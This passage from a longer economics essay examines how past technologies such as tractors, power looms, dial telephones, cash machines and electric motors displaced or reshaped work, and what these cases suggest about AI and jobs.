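Until then many farms kept both horses and tractors. In 1940, 23 percent of farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those also had horses or mules. By 1954 tractors outnumbered the animals by 4.69 million to 4.1 million, according to that year's census (Southeast AgNet, 2026). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba), a government study of the late 1950s, found that farmers were using their remaining animals mainly for the light work of pulling planters and cultivators.

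Early tractors also broke down often. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer who had bought one as a young man, told Olmstead and Rhode that before air filters improved, his tractors lost power and needed valve work within a year.

Price mattered as well, but horses became cheaper along with tractors. Tractor prices fell a great deal in the 1910s and early 1920s, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his best-selling Fordson from $625 to $395. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, after inflation. Tractors had reduced the demand for horses, and by freeing land that had grown their feed, they also helped to bring down the price of hay and oats. The spread of tractors therefore made horses a slightly better buy for farmers who had not switched.

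This effect reached places with hardly any tractors. In the states from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had one in 1925, but the price of horses had already fallen by half in five years. Dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South to keep them off the local market.

Larger farms adopted tractors sooner because they could spread the cost over more land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (the number of farms with one divided by the number without) by about 8 percent. Farmers who bought a tractor also often took on more land to justify the cost. Others ploughed their neighbours' land for a fee, so a small farm could use a tractor without owning one.

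By the study's measure, the growth of farms explains only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22 percent. Most of the rest is associated only with the passing of time. The study attributes much of it to better machines and to farmers learning about them, which is plausible, but it could also reflect anything the model leaves out.

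A chart of engines improving by 20 percent a decade would show none of this. At that rate, engines became only about twice as good between 1920 and 1959. When horses were replaced depended far more on whether tractors could drive between rows of maize.

Jones's claim that displacement comes suddenly does hold for farmers' investment decisions. A horse lasts many years, so the number of horses alive reflects choices made long before. Olmstead and Rhode therefore looked at breeding, and compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of rearing one. When the price fell relative to the cost, breeders soon produced fewer foals. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. By then horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, although they still supplied 60 percent of the power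 in use in 1930.

Farmers had largely decided to switch from horses to engines within about ten years, but the horses they already had worked on for decades. The animals' average age rose from about 9 in 1923 to over 12 by 1935. Comparatively few were slaughtered, at least up to the 1940s, and their numbers fell mainly because farmers didn't replace horses that died. In a human occupation, the matching early sign would be a drop in trainees and new hires while the number of people doing the job had hardly changed.

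### Leontief's comparison and the replies to it

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how industries depend on one another, was comparing workers with horses by 1979, before Jones did. He set out the argument most fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter.

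Leontief accepted that earlier machines had been good for workers. Steam and electricity replaced muscle, but someone had to control the new machinery, so demand for mental work rose and wages rose with it. He thought computers were different because they replace the mental work too. Any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced, and is no more guaranteed another job than a horse was. Accepting lower pay can only delay this, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, because machines can keep improving after wages have fallen as far as they can.

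Horse prices support the point about oats. Horses and their feed became much cheaper, which slowed the adoption of tractors, especially in the South, but did not stop it.

So far, the argument has been a poor forecast for people. When Leontief wrote, American unemployment was above 10 percent, and he believed it was rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016) points out that unemployment fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times in the following decades, and that the harm from new technology took the form of disrupted careers and unequal wages. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column, reported that most economists still rejected the comparison, though the consensus was "starting to fray".

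Leontief's defenders can point out that horses also did well for a century before they did badly. But this defence also weakens the theory. If good years for workers are what we would see before a collapse, they can't count as evidence against the theory, and the theory can't be used to predict when the collapse will come.

The best-known reply is *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), by the MIT economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee. They expect jobs to survive mainly because people want to deal with other people. Customers go back to a bar for the hospitality as well as the drink, and a good coach supplies motivation that an exercise video can't. Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not rely on the common argument that there will always be work because human wants are unlimited. They note that people's appetite for transport has grown enormously, and that this did nothing for horses.

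Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought that people would keep their advantage in dexterity, common sense and new ideas for at least another decade. That decade is now over, and the claim about ideas looks weaker since FunSearch, a system built on a language model, found new constructions for the cap set problem in mathematics in 2023.

Their other replies are about income. Unlike horses, people can own capital and live on what machines earn. They can also vote for higher minimum wages, restrictions on some machines or a dividend like Alaska's, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 from the state's oil fund in 2014. They can revolt if governments ignore them. These differences are real, but they would matter most if Leontief turned out to be right about jobs. The reply about capital is also currently weak for most people, since the poorer half of the population owns little more than 5 percent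 of the wealth, according to a figure that Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves quote.

Their claim that Leontief missed these differences is not quite fair. He wrote that if horses had been able to join the Republicans or the Democrats, Congress might have paid to put 20 million of them out to pasture. For people, he proposed shorter hours, earlier retirement and public payments on top of wages. Both sides expect that politics would decide how people live if demand for their labour collapsed, and they disagree mainly about how likely a collapse is.

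### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think such a collapse is nearly impossible because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything should do the task where the machine's lead is smallest, which frees the machine for tasks where its lead is larger. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues concluded from this that most workers would still have useful tasks in a heavily automated economy. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) applied the same argument to horses. After the 1910s an extra horse was not worth its feed and care, even though comparative advantage should have protected horses too.

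Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or check 200 invoices in a day, and a clerk can draft 1 contract or check 10 invoices. In the time each takes to draft one contract, the machine could check two invoices and the clerk could check ten. The clerk should therefore check invoices and leave the contracts to the machine, even though the machine is far better at both.

The clerk's ten invoices would take the machine a twentieth of a day. A firm that rents machines by the day will therefore pay the clerk at most a twentieth of the rent:

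highest daily wage = machine's daily rent × (10 / 200)

Suppose also that the clerk needs $80 a day to live.

| Machine's daily rent | Clerk's highest daily wage | Left after living costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4,000 | $200 | $120 |
| $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $50 | −$30 |

The clerk has the same comparative advantage in every row, and a firm would gain by hiring him at any wage below the one shown. In the last row, he has a job but can't live on the wage. A better machine has the same effect as a cheaper one. If the rent stays at $4,000 but the machine becomes four times as fast at both tasks, the clerk's wage again falls to $50. The principle guarantees that he is worth employing at some wage above zero, but that wage may not be enough to feed him.

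In practice even the job is uncertain, because an employee also needs a desk, supervision and someone to correct mistakes. If those cost more than $50 a day, the firm will not hire the clerk even for no pay. Something similar seems to have happened to horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but stables, vets and the farmer's time did not become similarly cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farms 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of animal care a year.

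Two things could keep the clerk from ending up worse off. First, machines that work for less also make many goods cheaper, so his living costs would fall too. In the last row they would have to fall by more than a third for him to break even, and housing might not get cheaper at all. Second, the machine might not be able to do everything. The example assumes that it can do both tasks. If every contract also needed a person to negotiate it, cheaper drafting would mean more contracts and more demand for negotiators. Wages could then rise as machines improved, much as Leontief thought they had done since the steam engine.

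In a comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the post's author uses a small model to work out how fast people's tools would have to improve. Goods come either from people working with equipment or from machines working alone, and investors put their money wherever it earns more. As the machines get better, less money goes into equipment for people, which drags their wages down. With the usual assumption that equipment accounts for a third of what people and equipment produce together, wages hold steady only if

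growth in the productivity of people with equipment = ⅓ × growth in the productivity of machines alone

If machines working alone improve by 10 percent a year, the technology that people work with has to improve by about 3.3 percent a year to stop wages falling. The author takes 1 to 2 percent as the normal rate. This is a toy model that leaves out customers who want to deal with a person. The author guesses that horses had almost none of this offsetting improvement after 1910. Breeders had made them heavier and stronger in the decades before, but while tractors were gaining a power take-off and rubber tyres, the amount of work a horse could do in a day stayed about the same.

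## Looms, telephone exchanges and cash machines

Unlike the tractor, which replaced the horse in ploughing, the power loom still needed a person to tend it. It has become the standard example of a machine that increased employment in the trade it entered. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) reports that power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew.

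### How cheaper cloth made work for weavers

If a yard of cloth takes 98 percent less labour, each weaver makes fifty times as much. Mills then have to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers busy, and more to hire others. They managed this because they competed on price, so cloth became cheaper as the labour per yard fell, and people who had owned very little of it bought far more.

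Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when this happens. Competition keeps the price of a yard close to the cost of the labour in it, so when weavers become 1 percent more productive, the price falls by about 1 percent. How much more cloth people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 percent. For small changes,

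growth in jobs = (ε − 1) × growth in output per worker

Jobs therefore grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 yards a day and earn $10, so a yard costs $1 and they sell 1,000 yards a day. A new loom doubles each weaver's output, and the price halves to 50 cents. The table uses Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity for American cotton cloth in 1810 and 1995, with an elasticity of exactly 1 in between.

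| Elasticity | Yards sold per day at 50 cents | Weavers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.13 (cotton, 1810) | 4,380 | 219 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.02 (cotton, 1995) | 1,014 | 51 |

The same loom more than doubles employment at the first elasticity and almost halves it at the last. Faster improvement would speed up either change, so Bessen rejects the common view that rapid progress in itself threatens jobs.

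The elasticity falls because people run out of uses for the product. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once they have both, they will buy little more cloth if the price falls further. The American industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of the loss. Steel and car manufacturing also gained jobs for decades while productivity rose quickly, and then lost them.

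Population growth probably helped the weavers more than this account suggests. Bessen reports that productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which would mean a little over three times as many workers. But if the hundredfold rise is a national total, as it seems to be, much of it came from population growth, because the US had about fourteen times as many people in 1900 as in 1800. Consumption per person would then have risen about sevenfold, too little to offset a thirtyfold rise in productivity. An industry in a country with a slowly growing population would get less help from this source.

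### The handloom weavers

Factory weavers were mostly new to the trade, and many were women and children. They replaced handloom weavers, who worked at home and set their own hours. In Britain, the earlier mechanization of spinning had made handloom weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and in the 1780s and 1790s a handloom weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

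Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, trace the fall in handloom weavers' pay that followed. In 1806 a weaver earned 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence, a fifth less than the factory worker, and by 1830 only 75. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. The weavers who testified wanted government help, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

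Anyone who had counted only jobs would have missed all of this, because the price of handloom weavers' labor, like the price of horses, fell long before their numbers did. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level for another decade. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) shows that they outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833. Some weavers stayed because they hated factory discipline. Many had nowhere else to go, since factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and no other local industry was booming.

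The power loom can't have caused the whole collapse. Average pay across all cotton workers had already fallen from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815, almost entirely because handloom weavers earned less. Yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. It is more likely that pay first fell because the trade was easy to learn and became overcrowded, and because war disrupted exports. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms.

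Workers elsewhere did not gain enough to make up for the weavers' losses. Using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that average real wages in Britain hardly rose until the 1830s. Other historians' figures are higher, and estimates of the total rise between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, but even 40 percent is only about half a percent a year. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

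British wages did rise strongly later in the century, and economists disagree about why. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new kinds of work on the railways and in heavy industry, along with trade unions and a wider right to vote. Bessen credits training, because factory wages stagnated until skills were standard enough for workers to take them to other employers. The two explanations imply different policies today, but it is hard to choose between them from the historical record because most of these changes came in the same few decades.

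### The American automation scare

Congress held hearings on automation in the mid-1950s, and public worry grew when unemployment reached 7 percent in 1961. In 1962 President Kennedy said that the main domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while automation replaced workers. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent his successor, Lyndon Johnson, a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group believed that cybernation would let industry produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Because jobs would then no longer be a reliable way to distribute income, the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

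Visitors to the World's Fair in New York that year saw exhibits of robots doing housework. In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, Cappelli (2026) recalls that the exhibits later moved to Disney World, where they presented the same robots as the future for another thirty years.

Congress responded to the scare by setting up a national commission, which reported in 1966. The commission accepted that machines put people out of work, but thought overall demand for goods and services mattered far more for how many people lost their jobs and how long they stayed unemployed. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Even so, it took the disruption seriously enough to recommend a minimum income for every family, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and two years of free further education.

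The next few years supported the commission. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to below 4 percent in 1966, and stayed there until the end of the decade. The memorandum was wrong that the link between jobs and income was already breaking. But a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War were raising demand, so the episode is good evidence that an economy with strong demand can absorb a great deal of automation, but weak evidence about what happens when demand is slack.

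### Telephone operators

National unemployment figures give little information about the particular people whose jobs a machine takes over. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and up to 15 percent of those born around 1900 may have done the job at some point. Then AT&T, which ran most of the network, began installing mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover, called a cutover, took a few minutes.

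AT&T's regional companies converted similar towns at very different times. Callers in Lawrence, Massachusetts, began dialling in December 1924, but callers in Lowell, ten miles away, didn't begin until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross searched old newspapers for the conversion dates and compared 261 smaller cities that had switched to dialling by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. They adjusted for population because AT&T tended to convert bigger places first.

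They also wanted to follow individual operators from one census to the next, which is hard when women change their names at marriage. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online, they traced more than 27,000 operators ten years forward and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Many of the women already in the job would soon have left anyway, since as many as 40 percent of operators quit each year. Ten years later, the cutover had reduced their chance of still being operators by 8 percentage points, or about a third. The harm fell mostly on women over 25, who were more likely to have made the job a career. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Operators of all ages who still had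 jobs worked in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of similar operators in cities without a cutover.

In a government survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again a year later, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and restaurants. Many had been out of work in between and now earned less.

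Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as their counterparts in other cities. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial jobs by 0.5. The youngest more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

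Feigenbaum and Gross think these jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the additional secretaries, for example, worked in local industries that had not employed any before. The demand effect that helped the factory weavers was missing, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover.

The finding about the next generation is less certain than it sounds. The cutovers removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66 percent of all young women in these cities, including those who did not work. The estimated effect on their employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is more than 0.8 percentage points either way. By the usual statistical standard, the data can't quite exclude the possibility that every lost job left one more young woman without work. They also can't exclude a 10 percent change in wages. And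 in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after cutovers, which fits the 1966 commission's emphasis on demand.

The slow spread of dialling across the country also helped. AT&T did not convert its last exchange until 1978, and the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930. When a city converted to dialling, the wider economy still had plenty of office jobs for young women looking for work. By contrast, a company can offer AI software for office work in every city on the same day, and much of that software also does typing and secretarial work.

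### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over much of tellers' work, yet the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen gives two reasons. A branch in an average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more urban branches. And once tellers spent less time counting cash, banks could have them sell loans and other services to customers they knew.

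Cutting tellers per branch from 20 to 13 and adding 43 percent more branches leaves 93 percent of the original tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss but not all. Banks opened more branches partly because each was cheaper to run, but also because the states and then Congress were removing limits on where banks could have them.

Many people who tell this story stop around 2010. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, and mentions Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among those who have drawn a hopeful lesson from the increase. The number has since fallen steeply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects tellers to lose another 44,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a decline of 13 percent. This implies that there were about 344,000 tellers in 2025, roughly 40 percent fewer than in 2010.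 The two sources may count tellers somewhat differently, but hardly by enough to explain a gap that large.

Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online banking and then smartphones gave customers less reason to visit them, and banks closed thousands. A forecaster who studied how well cash machines could do a teller's tasks would have predicted teller job losses too early, while one who relied on the record up to 2010 would not have predicted them at all. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, described AI's effect on jobs as still in "an ATM phase". If the comparison is good, job losses could still follow, as they did for tellers.

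People often quote a broader statistic from Bessen to make the same hopeful point. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had eliminated only one by 2010, elevator operator. A few others had disappeared for different reasons, such as boarding-house keepers, whose customers went elsewhere, and telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete.

This is a very easy test for an occupation to pass. Bank tellers would still pass if nine in ten lost their jobs, and American textile workers pass despite losing about 95 percent of theirs. The test also doesn't count the disappearance of telegraph operators' jobs as automation. The statistic does show that machines rarely take over every task in an occupation, and Bessen uses it mainly to make that point.

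### Jobs and AI in 2026

Recent forecasts about AI are as stark as any from the 1960s. Virk (2026), in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, collects several from 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI might destroy half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years, and predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expected AI to replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI said entire categories of jobs would disappear. Virk calls the idea that AI will take every job a myth with a kernel of truth, because AI also changes existing jobs and creates new ones.

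The weavers' history supports this reply only while people still do part of the work. If a machine does 98 percent of it, sales must rise fiftyfold to keep everyone employed. At 99 percent they must rise a hundredfold, and at 100 percent no increase in sales would save the jobs. Bessen, who first presented this analysis in 2017, expected automation to remain mostly partial for ten or twenty years because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks that people do. He accepted that AI might later replace many occupations completely, and that demand would then no longer protect them. AI has improved enormously since 2017, so the assumption that automation will remain partial needs checking again for each occupation.

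Even partial automation creates jobs only if customers want much more of the product. In Bessen's example, the number of paralegals grew while software for searching lawsuit documents spread. Software and medical advice may have similarly large unmet demand. Payroll processing probably doesn't, since a firm needs to pay each employee only once a month, however cheap the processing becomes.

Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, argues that replacing staff with AI costs much more than people assume. A company has to fit the system to its own work, keep it up to date and retain people to check its output and handle what it can't. Most of the expense comes at the start, while any savings from a smaller workforce are uncertain and come years later, so a finance director has good reason to hesitate. He cites research on public companies that had introduced AI, which found that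 three-quarters got little benefit and only 5 percent used it systematically. He also says that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over many jobs, and that some companies had blamed AI for layoffs with other causes.

Much of this argument is about timing. AT&T also faced high initial costs and years of preparation, and it long judged operators the better choice, until the switches improved and its growing network made operators more expensive. High initial costs can likewise delay the replacement of staff by AI without preventing it. These costs may also fall quickly if AI systems learn to do more of the fitting and checking themselves. Cappelli published the article in February 2026, so its evidence comes mainly from systems that companies have since replaced with better ones.

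He also argues that AI takes over tasks, while employers can only dismiss whole people. Programmers spend up to 70 percent of their time on things other than programming. If AI wrote the reports that take up a fifth of a school principal's time, the school would still need a principal. This argument applies much better to people who are the only ones doing their job than to members of large teams. If AI took over a fifth of the work of twenty people doing the same job, their firm could manage with sixteen. Banks did this when they cut the tellers in a branch from 20 to 13, although no machine could do everything a teller did.

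Evidence from earlier machines is also less one-sided than Cappelli suggests. He says that new industrial robots have coincided with growth in employment, while Acemoglu and Johnson cite research finding that robots reduced both employment and earnings. Both can be right, because a factory that buys robots may take business from its competitors and hire more people, while the competitors lay off even more.

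The clearest warning sign in the national figures is that workers' share of income in the United States has been falling for decades, with much of the decline coming after about 2000. Acemoglu and Johnson would expect automation to have this effect, because it usually lowers workers' share even when it creates jobs.

But the decline began long before companies used language models, and labour's share can fall while pay rises. If national income grows from $100 to $110 and total pay from $60 to $63, labour's share drops from 60 to about 57 percent even though workers earn more. Gross measures of national income also include the money that firms set aside as their equipment wears out. Data centres use expensive chips that last only a few years, so the investment boom could be lowering labour's share even where AI has not yet replaced anyone.

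## Electric motors in factories and the delay before productivity rose

How quickly a machine changes people's jobs depends on how quickly firms learn to use it. Economists' standard example of a slow start is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in 1990 with his paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but by about 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines (David's figures, quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Neither share reached half until about 1920, and factory productivity did not rise sharply until then.

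### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A factory in 1880 usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned a line shaft, a metal bar about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected the line shaft to shorter shafts and those shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. One broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers had to keep oiling the shafts and tightening the belts, and fire could spread between floors through the belt holes.

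The first factory owners to use electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept nearly all of the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill gained access to power from a dam upriver, but its factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. With this "group drive" they could switch off a department that had no work, and they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the savings lowered the total cost by less than 1 percent.

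The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, and it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. A shared motor needs only enough power for the group's average load, because the machines rarely all work at full power together, whereas a separate motor must handle its own machine's peak load.

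Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed between them. Cranes could carry heavy parts through the space that belts had filled. Roofs carried less weight, so buildings could be lighter. A growing firm could add machines without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old system.

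### Why the gains took another twenty years

Engineers who heard Crocker in 1901 knew most of the advantages of unit drive. But Devine concludes that unit drive did not become the usual form of electric drive until after the First World War. The table combines his figures for electric motors with a productivity index he reproduces, rescaled so that 1899 is 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked in manufacturing |
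| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

The electric share rose by about the same amount in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by 12 percent in the first decade and 72 percent in the second. Replacing steam with electricity therefore can't by itself explain the faster growth. A change in how factories used their motors fits the timing much better, though the evidence for that change is partly indirect. Nobody at the time counted how many factories used each system, so Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools.

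The delay had several causes. Many old factories still worked, and their owners could not profitably scrap them just to get a better layout. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their range to take a motor. Small firms often could not afford a generator, and in 1909 nearly two-thirds of factories' motor capacity still ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Steam turbines then made large power stations much cheaper to run, and by 1919 most of the motor capacity ran on bought electricity.

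Someone also had to design the new layout for each kind of factory. David thought this required architects and electrical engineers experienced in the new approach, and that expertise took time to build up. Detroit Edison, a power company, tried to speed up adoption in 1905 by lending manufacturers motors and doing the engineering and installation for free.

### What else happened in the 1920s

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped from less than 1 percent a year over about three decades to more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than luck in a few industries.

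The rising cost of labour was a second common cause, alongside electrification. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this, and Congress then restricted immigration. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to general prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the two causes reinforced each other, because electrified plants gave employers more reason to want experienced, reliable staff and made those staff more productive. They also credit high investment in the 1920s, which paid for the new buildings.

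The forty-year delay depended partly on circumstances outside the technology itself. If immigration had ended in 1900, or cheap power had arrived ten years sooner, the productivity surge might well have come earlier. Treating forty years as the normal delay for a technology like electric motors means assuming that circumstances will be about as unhelpful as they were then.

Electricity is now the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Of the criteria David and Wright quote for such technologies, strong complementarity with other technologies is the one that explains the delay. A motor was far more useful in a factory with a new layout and redesigned machine tools than in an old one. AI seems to qualify as a general-purpose technology too. But economists have also put lasers, chemical engineering and flexible manufacturing on the list, and David and Wright worry that history may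 be too short for so many separate revolutions. If lasers qualify, we learn little about how large AI's effects will be by calling it a general-purpose technology.

### Solow's remark about computers

David wrote about electric motors to explain why computers had not visibly raised productivity. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (the Stand-Up Economist blog traced this often misattributed line to its source). *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988, and only 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996, while offices were filling with personal computers.

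Economists offered several explanations. Some thought that the statistics missed real improvements, such as airline booking lines that stayed open all night, and others that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, considers the possibility that computers weren't "everywhere" in an economic sense, because they were a small part of the country's capital. David reports Daniel Sichel's estimate that computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income around 1990. At that share, hardware could add only about 0.15 of a percentage point to annual growth, even though the stock of it was growing by 17 percent a year.

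David's explanation was that the economy was still at a stage equivalent to 1900. Firms had bought personal computers but mostly used them for tasks that required the least reorganisation, such as producing better-looking reports and slides, much as factories had first used electric motors to drive their old line shafts.

He also claimed that computers were spreading at almost exactly the pace of factory motors. Motors that drove individual tools and machines had increased their share of horsepower by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers had increased their share of the services of all business equipment by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is less exact than these figures suggest, because his computer data stopped in 1992 and he extrapolated the rest. Over the years for which he had data, computers' share grew by about 31 percent a year. At that rate, it would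 grow by the same factor in 13 years as the motors' share did in 15, so he was still right that the two spread at a similar pace.

David called the error that hype encourages here "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age. People see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When they meet those obstacles, they tend to be disappointed and decide that it was all hype, which can be just as wrong. Productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, and David looked prescient.

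### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but they mostly miss the lasting value of a year spent redesigning procedures and retraining staff. During that year, the statistics mostly show a firm that is paying its staff and producing less. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this distorts official productivity figures. The figures are too low while firms are building these uncounted assets and too high later, when the assets start to raise output. On a graph, the error first dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

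Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It adopts a new technology and for three years assigns some employees to redesigning the work. Each of them produces $100,000 of improvements a year, which nobody counts as output. Every dollar of improvements adds 20 cents to the firm's output in each later year.

| Year | Staff redesigning the work | Goods produced | Uncounted improvements | Measured productivity |
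| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2 million | $1.0 million | 92 |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9 million | $0.5 million | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5 million | $0 | 105 |

In year 2, for example, the 90 remaining staff make $9 million of goods, and the first year's improvements add $200,000. By year 4 the firm has $2.5 million of improvements, which add $500,000 a year.

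Total factor productivity, correctly measured, is 100 in every row. In year 1 the firm still produces $10 million in total, but $1 million of it is improvements. In year 4 it produces 5 percent more because it has a new asset that statisticians don't know about, just as it would with an extra machine. The extra goods are real and the firm is better off, but a reader of the official figures would think that the technology did serious damage in year 1 and then made the firm rapidly more efficient.

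For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how fast investment is growing:

understatement of annual productivity growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here *m* is the uncounted investment that goes with each counted dollar, *s* is counted investment in the technology as a share of output, *g_I* is the growth rate of that investment, and *g_K* is the growth rate of the stock already installed. If *m* is 9, *s* is 1 percent, investment grows by 30 percent a year and the stock by 20 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 10 percent while the stock still grows by 20 percent, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error in measured productivity growth disappears.

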